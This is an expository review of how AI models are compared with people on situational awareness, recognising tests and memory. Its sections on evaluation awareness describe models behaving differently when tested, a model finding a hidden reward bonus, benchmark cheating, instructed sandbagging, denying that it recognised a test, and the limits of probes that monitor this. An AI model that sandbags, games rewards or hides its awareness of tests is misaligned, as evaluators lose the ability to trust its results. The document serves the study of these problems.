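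A fairer test of projection would stop a video four seconds before something happens and count only answers that arrive within those four seconds. Researchers could repeat the test with two seconds and with ten, then plot accuracy against warning time for both people and models. Some benchmarks already use streaming video, which arrives bit by bit. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, lists two of them, EgoSAT and EgoStream. Streaming stops a model from looking ahead, but it imposes a deadline only if late answers count as wrong.

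Testers could adapt SAGAT for an AI agent. Software can save the complete state of an agent and its simulator, so a tester could copy both in the middle of a task, question the copy and let the original continue. The questions would not disturb the original's task, whereas a freeze might disturb a person's. The games in *EMemBench* already keep the kind of log that would supply the correct answers. The benchmark's question about how many wooden swords the player had at step 120 would be a fair test of awareness if the tester asked it at step 120.

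Blanking the screens is harder to reproduce. If the latest images stay in the copy's context window, it can re-examine them and find a van that the original agent had ignored. If the tester removes them, the copy has only the agent's notes. The second version is closer to what a person in a simulator faces, but it depends heavily on the harness. Running both would be useful because if the copy can find a van in the images but not in the notes, the agent could have noticed it and probably didn't.

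A correct answer from the copy doesn't establish that the original was using the information. The tester can check that by watching the original, which is still driving. If the copy correctly answers that the gap will close in four seconds but the original doesn't brake, the original had the information and failed to act on it, a failure that questions alone would not have revealed.

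## Situational awareness as knowledge of one's own circumstances

In the AI-safety sense, situational awareness includes a model's knowledge that it is a language model. An AI agent could drive along a motorway, notice every van and predict every gap in the traffic without knowing this.

Suppose Marta tells the AI assistant helping with her kitchen that she no longer wants oak, and asks it to remember. An assistant with a good grasp of its own circumstances would know that its weights don't change during use, work out that the session will end and that it has a log, and write her decision down. An assistant that knew just as much about kitchens but lacked that grasp might promise to remember and then recommend oak again next week.

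### What the definitions have in common

According to *Situational awareness in Large Language Models*, a forum post that summarises the early literature, Ajeya Cotra introduced the term "situational awareness" to AI safety. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback. She uses the term for a cluster of skills that includes making predictions about yourself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding what shaped you, and knowing where you stand relative to others who may have power over you. She worries that a model with these skills would learn what its human raters reward, including what they reward by mistake, and behave well only to get the reward.

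Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum. A video-game character that gives no sign of knowing about a world outside the game is near the bottom. OpenAI's GPT-3 had some relevant knowledge, such as that language models exist, but it couldn't consistently predict text describing its own design and training. Laboratory mice may grasp that humans control their surroundings, but not what an experiment is. Dogs know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren are further up, followed by a junior lawyer who knows that how much she drinks with colleagues after work will affect whether she makes partner.

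Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define situational awareness more narrowly, as a model's ability to identify which parts of its extensive general knowledge apply to itself and its context, and to use them when choosing actions. They stress that researchers can test this ability through behaviour and shouldn't confuse it with awareness in philosophy or psychology, so the definition doesn't depend on consciousness.

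The most exact definition is in Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. On their account, a model is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is in, where the stages differ enough to tell apart.
3. Its knowledge of both is self-locating, meaning that it knows the facts are about itself.

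They explain the third condition with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads about Brad Pitt in a newspaper. If the article says that Pitt needs daily medication for a serious illness, he learns a fact about himself, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Pitt.

The three definitions suggest three parts that a test could measure: knowing facts about oneself, inferring where one is, and acting on both. Marta's assistant needs to know that its weights stay fixed, infer that it is in a session with a log, and write a note. An assistant can have one part without the others. For example, it may explain correctly that its weights don't change in use, then promise two messages later to remember something forever.

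Early tests mostly covered whether models knew facts about themselves. In 2022, Perez and colleagues asked models about their architecture and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo and colleagues later put the same questions to an early version of GPT-4, which answered 85% correctly. But they are more concerned with models that use such knowledge without prompting, and asking a model about its training already prompts it to think about it.

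### Acting on facts met only in training

Berglund and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could use a fact from its training when nothing in the conversation mentioned it. For example, a model might be trained on a paper that describes a safety test and later take that test without being told the test's name. They call this skill out-of-context reasoning because the fact is in the model's weights, not its context window.

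Testing this with real facts would be difficult, since nobody knows exactly what a model has absorbed from its training data. The researchers therefore invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit, and tested models in three steps:

1. They trained a model further on descriptions of the chatbots, such as the statement that one called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers.
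2. They asked the model, in English, to reply to an ordinary question as Pangolin. The prompt didn't mention German.
3. They checked whether the reply was in German. The model could not write out any reasoning first.

After extra training on the same description repeated 300 times, GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Replacing the repeats with 300 different wordings raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots at work helped further, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

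In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best average score was 9%, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one wording of the prompt.

Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them. This is good evidence that recalling facts and acting on them need separate tests, since these models would have scored nearly full marks on a questionnaire about what Pangolin does.

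In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for writing film reviews, with up to one point for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of ten points for writing in German. A model trained on text about Pangolin soon found the bonus, wrote 88% of its replies in German and averaged about 9.2 points. A model trained on text that didn't mention Pangolin never found the bonus and stayed below one point.

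However, these experiments do not test the self-locating condition. The model had to answer as Pangolin, which it could do without taking itself to be Pangolin, just as the amnesiac could do an impression of Brad Pitt. Berglund and colleagues present out-of-context reasoning as a building block of situational awareness and say that even scores near 100% would not show a dangerous form of it. The models tested, from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, are also far less capable than today's.

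This design is unusually easy to adapt for people because it uses invented facts. Volunteers could read about the seven chatbots among other material, then return a week later and play one of them without being reminded of its habit. A question about how a model was trained has no obvious equivalent for people.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset and AwarenessBench

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to test models on their own circumstances more directly. *AwarenessBench* takes three kinds of task from it. The first tests whether a model answers as if it had a human body and life, or overestimates what it can influence. In the second, the model continues a short text and later has to tell its own continuation from the human original. In the third, the model reads a piece of text and has to judge whether it would see such text in training, in testing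 or in real use.

*AwarenessBench* combines these tasks with material from many other sources. Its four dimensions come from *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts awareness by what one is aware of: one's own thinking, oneself, other people and society, or the rest of the environment. The benchmark divides these dimensions into 15 functions and contains 14,381 items. The last column of the table gives the number of items in the version for people.

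| Dimension | Function | What the test-taker does | Items | For people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Monitoring | Names the conditions used to solve a puzzle | 200 | 20 |
| | Evaluation | Gives confidence in answers to expert exam questions | 2,265 | 15 |
| | Reporting | Rates own metacognition on a questionnaire | 18 | 18 |
| Self-awareness | Knowledge boundary | Judges whether it can solve an exam question | 4,530 | 15 |
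| | Minimal self | Recognises what it is and what it can't do | 1,456 | left out |
| | Self-recognition | Picks out its own writing | 1,200 | set at 100 |
| | Self-image | States preferences in ten separate sessions | 520 | left out |
| Social awareness | Theory of mind | Works out what others believe | 156 | 10 |
| | Pragmatic reasoning | Finds the implied meaning of a remark | 240 | 10 |
| | Cultural norms | Judges behaviour by a country's customs | 150 | 10 |
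| | Social cues | Infers feelings and motives from a short account | 127 | 10 |
| Situational awareness | Causal inference | Identifies causes and effects in a passage | 364 | 15 |
| | Misuse understanding | Chooses responses to harmful requests | 150 | set at 100 |
| | Dynamic planning | Chooses a plan for rearranging blocks | 1,805 | 10 |
| | Stage judgement | Says which stage of a model's life a text belongs to | 1,200 | 20 |

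The total of 14,381 items makes the benchmark look broader than it is. Nearly half come from the same 453 exam questions, which each model answers repeatedly for the evaluation and knowledge-boundary scores. The researchers average the scores for the functions within each dimension and then average the four dimensions, so a function's weight doesn't depend on its number of items. The 18-item questionnaire counts for a twelfth of the overall score, while the 4,530 knowledge-boundary items count for a sixteenth.

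Of the 18 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the full benchmark with 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5-Thinking with 63.6. The newest of the 18 came out in August 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. The full set of 14,381 questions was too large for anyone to answer, so they chose 153 that covered a range of difficulty and preserved the differences between models. Participants had up to five hours and received $70. They could use a calculator and translation tools but no search engine or AI. The researchers screened the answers for signs of rushing or guessing and replaced five participants.

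### A lead of 0.1 points

On the human subset, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model scored 57.9. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The researchers conclude that the best model surpasses the human average overall.

The lead over the engineers is far too small to support that. Suppose all 153 items were simply right or wrong, and a test-taker got 66.7% of them. The standard error, which shows how much the score would typically vary with a different draw of similar questions, would be:

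√(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 153) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

This is only a rough guide, because the total is a weighted composite and some items have no right answer. Averaging over 12 engineers also reduces the effect of individual luck, but not the effect of which questions the researchers chose. Still, a lead of 0.1 is less than a thirtieth of the standard error, so it is too small to show who is better.

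Model scores depend heavily on which questions are included. On the functions that people took, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45.8 with the full set of items and 58.7 with the human subset. Because changing the questions can shift a model's score by 13 points, the test can't settle a difference of a tenth of a point.

The human totals also include two scores that the researchers assigned instead of measuring in the 36 participants. In a pilot study, three people got everything right on self-recognition and misuse understanding, so the researchers dropped both from the human test and gave all three groups 100 on each. With minimal self and self-image left out, self-recognition makes up half of self-awareness, or an eighth of the total, and misuse understanding makes up another sixteenth. If the researchers used their usual weights, the two assigned scores account for 18.75 of the engineers' 66.7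 points, and the engineers averaged only about 59 on the functions they were tested on. If people's true score on self-recognition were 80, every group's total would fall by 2.5 points.

GPT-5-Thinking scored 64.7 on the functions that people were also tested on. The weights differ slightly from those behind the 59, but the comparison suggests that the best models may have been further ahead on the shared tasks than the headline result implies. The choice of questions also favoured people. For causal inference and all four social functions, the researchers removed every question that three particular models had all answered correctly, which left questions that models find hard but people may not.

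The researchers also report that models beat all three human groups on 9 of 13 functions. This count uses the highest model score on each function, which may come from a different model each time. People were assigned a score of 100 on two functions, which no model can beat, so models won 9 of the 11 functions they could win. The median model beat people on only one, stage judgement. Elsewhere in the paper, the median model is 26.9% ahead of the best human group on social awareness, which is very hard to reconcile with people being ahead on all four social functions.

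People's clearest advantage was in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group was 50.6% above the median model. Half of that human score is the assigned 100. The other half comes from the knowledge-boundary test, which gives credit for correctly judging whether one can solve an expert-level question. Someone who guesses every answer from four options and always says she couldn't solve the question will get credit about three-quarters of the time. A model that can solve half the questions has a much harder judgment to make. So the human lead may be due more to people's lack of subject knowledge than to their self-awareness.

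The results do not show that people are more alike than models, although the researchers suggest they do. Scores for the three human groups differed by an average of 9.4 points per function, compared with 45.3 for the 18 models. But each human score is an average over 12 people, which hides most of the variation between individuals.

### Questions with no human counterpart

The human test omits minimal self and self-image because they don't transfer to people. For minimal self, a model should deny having a body, but a person who did so would be wrong. Self-image measures whether preferences stay the same across ten sessions. The model can't remember any of these sessions, but a person would remember what she said in the first one.

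One way to compare models with people is to ask people corresponding questions about their own lives. If a tester asks a model whether it can read a file that nobody has given it, she could ask a person whether he can read a letter through a sealed envelope. Both questions test whether the test-taker knows its own limits. However, healthy adults nearly always get such questions right, just as they nearly always know who they are, where they are and what day it is when a doctor checks for a head injury. Because of this ceiling effect, the questions can show that a model falls short of ordinary human competence, but not that it exceeds it.

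Cotra's spectrum suggests harder counterparts. A tester could ask a junior lawyer to predict which of two memos her boss will prefer, ask a model to predict which of two answers its human raters will prefer, and check both predictions against the actual choices. This would measure how well the lawyer and the model understand the people who judge their work. But the lawyer may have watched her boss for years, and there is no neutral way to decide how much experience with raters would be equivalent.

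Matching facts about models to facts about people is even harder. *AwarenessBench* points out that a person needn't know how many bones she has, but should know that she can't fly to Mars. It is unclear whether the number of layers in a model's network is more like the number of bones or the inability to fly to Mars, and the answer would largely decide whether people or models scored higher.

A human test of self-recognition can seem comparable to the model's test but measure a different ability. The researchers argue that people can tell their own painting from a Van Gogh even after many years. But people would normally rely on episodic memory of painting it, whereas the model has no memory of writing its text and has to go by style. A closer human test, on which few people would score 100%, would have people write hundreds of short passages, wait until they had forgotten them, and then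 pick them out from passages by similar writers.

The second remedy is to give people the same questions and have them answer as a language model should. This measures what they know about how companies build and use models, and how well they reason from that knowledge. It doesn't measure self-knowledge, because a machine-learning engineer would do much better than a novelist even though both know who they are. It tests the first two of Berglund's conditions but not the third.

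Stage judgement tests people on a model's circumstances rather than their own, because every stage a text can belong to is a stage in a model's life cycle. This is the only task on which the median model beat people, and the result doesn't mean that the model knows its own circumstances better than people know theirs. Participants had to decide what kind of text developers use for training or testing, which most high-school students have never had a reason to learn.

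Role-play is more useful as a control, with people answering as the model would. If people can match a model's score after reading one page about how models work, reaching that score takes no more knowledge than the page contains, and the model could have memorised that in training. Role-play also complicates the testing of models that have learned only to predict text. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* points out that such a model can play many different characters, so a tester has to decide whose awareness she is measuring.

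The third remedy is to give no human score and compare the model with an answer key, with chance and with other models. This measures whether the model is right about itself, which is often all that a developer needs to know, for example when it is worried that its model knows too much about its training. However, the results can't show that the model matches people on that function, and any overall comparison has to leave the function out of both scores. *AwarenessBench* gave no human score for two functions. It also assigned people 100 on two others, which is riskier because the total then includes a guess about people as if it were a measurement.

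For facts about being a model, it seems most honest to leave out the human score. Tests of inference and action are easier to match between people and models, because a tester can put both in circumstances that are new to them. For example, a temporary worker could start an office job without a briefing and have to work out her role and who checks her work from a folder of emails. A model could get the same folder and the same job. The tester could ask both what their role is, then see whether they send a draft to the right person for approval without being told to. Neither would have years of experience to draw on, and the same answer key would apply to both.

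### Do planning and causal inference belong here?

*AwarenessBench* counts four functions as situational awareness, but only stage judgement clearly concerns the model's own circumstances. The causal questions are about events in a written passage, and the planning questions are about stacks of blocks. A model could answer all of those questions without knowing that it is a model, so high scores on them would not be evidence that it meets any of Berglund's three conditions.

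The benchmark includes causal inference and planning because it defines situational awareness more broadly. Li and colleagues define it as keeping an accurate picture of the external environment and anticipating future states, which is close to Endsley's sense. Causal inference fits that definition fairly well, since understanding a situation often means knowing what caused it. Planning fits less well because it requires a goal and a choice of actions, as well as a prediction of what will happen. In the block puzzles, nothing changes unless the planner moves a block.

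Measuring planning separately from situational awareness in the AI-safety sense is more informative than combining them. The better argument for including planning is that acting on knowledge of one's circumstances often requires a plan, but a combined score wouldn't show whether a model that failed to act on its circumstances lacked the knowledge or couldn't plan. Berglund and colleagues also treat long-term planning as a separate ability, one that would make a situationally aware model with bad goals more dangerous.

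Misuse understanding is a borderline case of situational awareness. Recognising that a user has harmful aims is part of a model's knowledge of how people are using it. In this test, though, the model chooses among prewritten refusals and offers of help, so a model that has learned to prefer refusals could score very well without understanding the request.

The functions closest to the AI-safety definitions are stage judgement, minimal self and self-recognition, all from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Together they make up less than a fifth of a model's total score on the full benchmark. Of these, the 36 participants took only stage judgement, answering 20 questions about a life other than their own.

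## Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it rather than using it for real work. It is the part of situational awareness on which people and models can most easily answer the same question, because both can read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and judge whether the user was testing the assistant or wanted its help. The median model beat people on only one task in *AwarenessBench*, stage judgement, which is a version of this question. That task uses short pieces of text, which give a reader less evidence than whole conversations do.

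### Ranking a thousand transcripts

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. The tests included exam questions, software-engineering tasks and attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the real transcripts included ordinary users' chats.

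The models' score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose a model rates three test transcripts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real ones at 0.6 and 0.2. Each test transcript can be paired with each real one, which makes six pairs. The model ranks the test transcript higher in five of them and goes wrong only where 0.4 meets 0.6:

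AUROC = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a model that rates everything as a likely test can still score 1 if it rates all the real tests higher than the rest.

The best model in Needham's study scored 0.83 overall. On agentic transcripts, which record a model using tools over many steps, the best score was 0.95.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the human result for the 500 chat transcripts in Needham's collection in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Of the 37 models with publicly downloadable weights that they tested on the same transcripts, Qwen3-14B did best.

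| | AUROC | Transcripts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.819 | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.714 | 66.0% |

People were best at ranking the transcripts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified more of them correctly. Even if the annotators judged all 500, the standard error of their accuracy would be about two percentage points, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The best model's overall score of 0.83 includes the agentic transcripts, so it is not comparable with the human score of 0.819.

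The results also depend heavily on who the annotators were. An AI researcher who has seen hundreds of benchmark questions would recognise the style of many of these transcripts, whereas someone who uses a chatbot only to plan holidays would have to judge whether each request sounded sincere.

### Newer models, but no people

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and stronger models have come out since.

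The study had no human judges, so Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 doesn't show that it beats the people who scored 0.819 on other transcripts. The method also favours the models, because Li and colleagues chose different questions for each one. From a pool of 20, such as whether an exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need, they picked the set of up to five that worked best for that model on a sample of the transcripts. Using Needham's fixed set of questions instead lowered some scores by as much as 0.08, more than the gap between 0.89 and 0.819.

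The procedure would be easy to use with people, though, because each question has two possible answers and the rating is the share of answers that point to a test. Some other ways of getting ratings would not transfer. Few people could meaningfully follow the instruction in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) to give a probability with at least seven decimal places, which is meant to stop the model from falling back on stock answers such as 0.5.

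A human study would also have to control for which model wrote the assistant's replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions in which one of the six had been the assistant. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. When the researchers kept only the users' first messages and had each judge write its own replies, the order reversed, and the requests to Claude looked the most like tests. The judges had therefore responded partly to Claude's style. People might do the same, and their scores would then depend on which assistants' transcripts they read.

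### Four abilities under one name

Researchers often treat four different things as evaluation awareness in models, and each has a counterpart in a learner driver out with an examiner. She might recognise the route from a practice book, notice that the traffic cones look oddly arranged, or believe that her passenger is assessing her. She might also check her mirrors more often because of that belief.

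*Recognising a known benchmark* mostly relies on semantic memory and is often a sign of contamination. A model can know where a question comes from without concluding anything about who is asking it now. But a model can also cheat by using its knowledge that a task is an evaluation. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of web research, as an example.

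*Noticing that a prompt looks artificial* requires no memory of the particular test. A model can score well at this by recognizing the format that benchmark questions tend to share, rather than the prompt's purpose. Nayan and colleagues checked for this with 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that some genuine requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Gemma2-9B-Instruct, which had scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts, scored 0.508 on these prompts. It called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, including the genuine requests. The best open model scored only 0.622.

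*Believing that one is being assessed* goes further. "Belief" here means a state inside the model that represents the situation as a test and can affect what the model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remarks that a prompt looks like a test question from remarks that somebody intends to evaluate the model. Qwen3.5-27B remarked that the prompt looked like a test question on 34.5% of the exam questions used from the MMLU benchmark, but never that somebody intended to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it made the first kind of remark on 0.5% of requests and the second on 14%.

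The wording of a question can reveal the same difference. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether certain software-engineering tasks came from a benchmark, it almost always answered yes. When they asked whether the tasks' purpose was to do practical work or to measure performance, it almost always chose practical work. It gave a similar answer for a spreadsheet task that included the sentence "We will also grade your final message", on the grounds that real workplaces review work too. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the sentence as clear evidence of a test.

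*Acting on the belief* matters most for safety, and the evidence on it is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about evaluation changed how often it took covert actions, and another, by Knecht and colleagues (2026), that found at most small effects on open models' answers. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, while adding a statement that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. We would not expect the second result if the models behaved well only for graders. One possible explanation is that telling a model the situation is real makes the prompt sound like a test.

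Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant: models that were better at spotting tests in the chat transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed. A model's score on the chat transcripts barely predicted how it would do when format and purpose varied separately. Human scores on the transcript task would therefore be a baseline for that task only, not for evaluation awareness in general.

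### Looking for a belief that the model does not state

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest way to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested is to have another model search this reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". This method requires no access to the model's internal workings, and it uses text written during the task rather than answers to later questions.

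A model may recognise a test and not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three answers to each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour varies with how its reasoning frames the test, so researchers should report each kind of framing separately instead of one overall rate.

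The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers commonly use a linear probe, which works like this:

1. They give the model matched examples, some that point to a test and some that point to real use.
2. They record the numbers that the model computes at one of its layers.
3. They find the direction in which the two sets of numbers differ most on average.
4. They measure how far a new prompt moves the model in that direction.

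In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell tests from real use. The probe they chose for further experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction, so prompt length alone does not explain its success.

A successful probe shows that the model contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses this information or concludes that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found probes that scored above 0.7 in all six of their models, but the prompts that a probe rated as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make the model mention a test.

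Researchers can look for a causal link by changing the internal activity. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity changed most when a model wrote that it was being tested. Holding these neurons' activity at its usual level nearly eliminated such remarks. In one model, QwQ-32B, it also made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

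An intervention aimed at evaluation awareness can change behaviour through other mechanisms, so the fall in QwQ-32B's refusals does not show that the model had refused more because it thought it was in a test. The loss of remarks about being tested accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall, and about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. Refusals also fell in answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway.

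All these methods lack an answer key, because researchers know which prompts came from a test but not which ones the model recognised as a test at the time. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. These described a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed remarks about evaluation in the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The team then tested whether three kinds of internal measurement, all developed on the original model, could predict the sign before it appeared.

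None of the methods could reliably tell a test from real use. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best version of any method reached 0.72. On one set, even the best versions were close to chance.

This is discouraging, but the sign may not be a good label for belief. It appeared on 99.7% of the MMLU questions and only 5% of the harmful requests, and it tended to appear where the original model would have mentioned a test question rather than someone's intention to evaluate it. It may therefore mean something closer to "this looks like an exam". A probe for the belief that an evaluator is present could fail to predict the sign and still detect that belief correctly.

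### What developers report

Developers publish some figures on how often models recognize tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Most are based on what the model says unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues quote a more informative comparison from Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the UK AI Security Institute also asked the models after the interaction whether it was a test.

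| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned unprompted that it was in a test | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The unprompted figures suggest that the newer model is less aware of tests, while the answers to the direct question suggest the opposite. The 45.5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Opus 4.6 mistakes real use for a test, because a model that had simply become more suspicious would also identify more tests.

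Heidari and colleagues report, from another passage in a 2026 Anthropic system card, that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was misaligned. The model had so often said it was being evaluated that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### When the test changes the answer

Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it is being tested may create the evaluation awareness the question is meant to detect. AUROC helps because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which stays the same if the question raises every rating equally. But the question might raise suspicion more for an ambiguous real conversation than for an obvious test, which could change the order.

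A model could also recognise the test and deny having done so, and a model that is better at recognising tests is better placed to do this. Li and colleagues treat the score from direct questions as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, and they acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption.

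The same ability can distort other measurements. An assistant that recognises a memory test might take careful notes about an imaginary kitchen and then keep poor ones for Marta. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the model must have been avoiding answers it knew to be right. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in real use restored 83% of the lost accuracy. The experiment shows how much a score can depend on what a model believes about its situation, but it doesn't show that models sandbag on their own initiative, because this model was following instructions.

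Psychologists have long had similar problems when they test people. Feng and colleagues compare evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is observing them, and to demand characteristics, the cues participants use to guess what an experimenter wants. A volunteer in a memory experiment may try much harder to remember something than she would at home.

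A model that recognises the test is less of a problem for comparing abilities than it first seems, because the people who provide the human baseline also know they are in a study. The simplest way to match the model and the people is to tell both that it is a test and ask both to do their best. That removes a difference in what they know, although it can't guarantee that either will try.

Predicting behaviour in real use is harder. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Everything the model reads then comes from real use, and the tester can repeat the experiment any number of times, which would be impossible with a person. But the earlier replies may be in another model's style. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages and found that this style still influenced judges' ratings.

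Models may also mistake real use for a test. On prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B remarked on an intention to evaluate it 9.5% of the time. Some of those users may have been testing a chatbot. But if a model often mistakes ordinary use for a test, it may behave then as it does in tests, which would make its test results a somewhat better guide to real use.

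## What matching humans can mean, and how to collect the human scores

Suppose fifty volunteers and a model take the same memory test, and all of them know it is a test and try hard. The claim that the model matches humans could then mean that it scores at least as well as the volunteers, that its scores have a similar average and spread to theirs, or that it forgets the same things they do.

Which of these matters depends on what the model is for. Marta wants an assistant that remembers at least as much about her kitchen as a person would, and she doesn't need it to forget as people do. A company that trains an AI tutor on simulated students needs those students to forget, because students who remembered every lesson would teach the tutor to go too fast. They also need to forget the same parts of a lesson as real students do, so that the tutor learns which parts to repeat. These aims can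 conflict, because improving a model's memory from average to perfect helps it outscore more people but also makes it less like most of them.

### Ten memory tasks

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tasks, mostly adapted from classic psychology experiments, to 50 people and nine language models. Each model did each task 50 times, to match the number of people. The table shows average scores for people and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first with ordinary access to the material and then with a memory that holds at most four notes.

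| Task | What the test-taker does | Maximum | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, four notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats a list of digits | 20 | 6.88 | 20.00 | 19.00 |
| Reverse digit span | Repeats the list backwards | 20 | 5.90 | 20.00 | 12.00 |
| N-back | Says whether a letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Word recognition | Says whether a word has appeared before | 100 | 34.5 | 100.0 | 19.2 |
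| Variable mapping | Keeps track of who lives where as people move | 10 | 6.79 | 8.84 | 8.68 |
| Map | Finds routes on a memorised map | 15 | 10.98 | 15.00 | 14.92 |
| Crafting | Combines materials by memorised recipes | 15 | 12.57 | 15.00 | 14.96 |
| Factual questions | Answers questions about an encyclopedia passage | 10 | 7.08 | 10.00 | 9.54 |
| Story questions | Answers questions about the order of events | 10 | 7.96 | 9.80 | 8.58 |
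| Story recall | Retells a story as exactly as possible | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Wang and colleagues treat the last three tasks as tests of episodic memory. The case is strongest for the story questions, because they ask when events happened relative to one another, whereas someone could answer the factual questions using newly learned semantic memory.

All nine models repeated lists of 20 digits, the longest in the test. Llama 3 8B reversed only about nine digits on average, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking did worse than people at keeping track of who lived where, scoring 4.56 against their 6.79, although Wang and colleagues describe the models as near-perfect on all ten tasks. The models also took the tests open-book, with the material still in their context window, while people had to answer after it had disappeared.

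Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score of exactly zero on N-back probably doesn't measure its memory. Every answer is "same" or "different", so even someone guessing would get some right. The model most likely gave its answers in the wrong form. With the four-note memory, which came with different instructions, it scored 0.85.

### The distance between two sets of scores

Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, to measure how closely a model's scores resembled people's. It treats each set of scores as a heap of earth spread along the scale and measures the least work needed to shovel one heap into the shape of the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

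With two groups of equal size, this is easy to work out by hand. Sort both sets of scores, pair lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and average the gaps. Suppose three people have digit spans of 5, 7 and 9, and three runs of a model all reach 20:

Distance = (15 + 13 + 11) ÷ 3 = 13 digits

Distance as a share of the 20-point scale = 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65

Likeness = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

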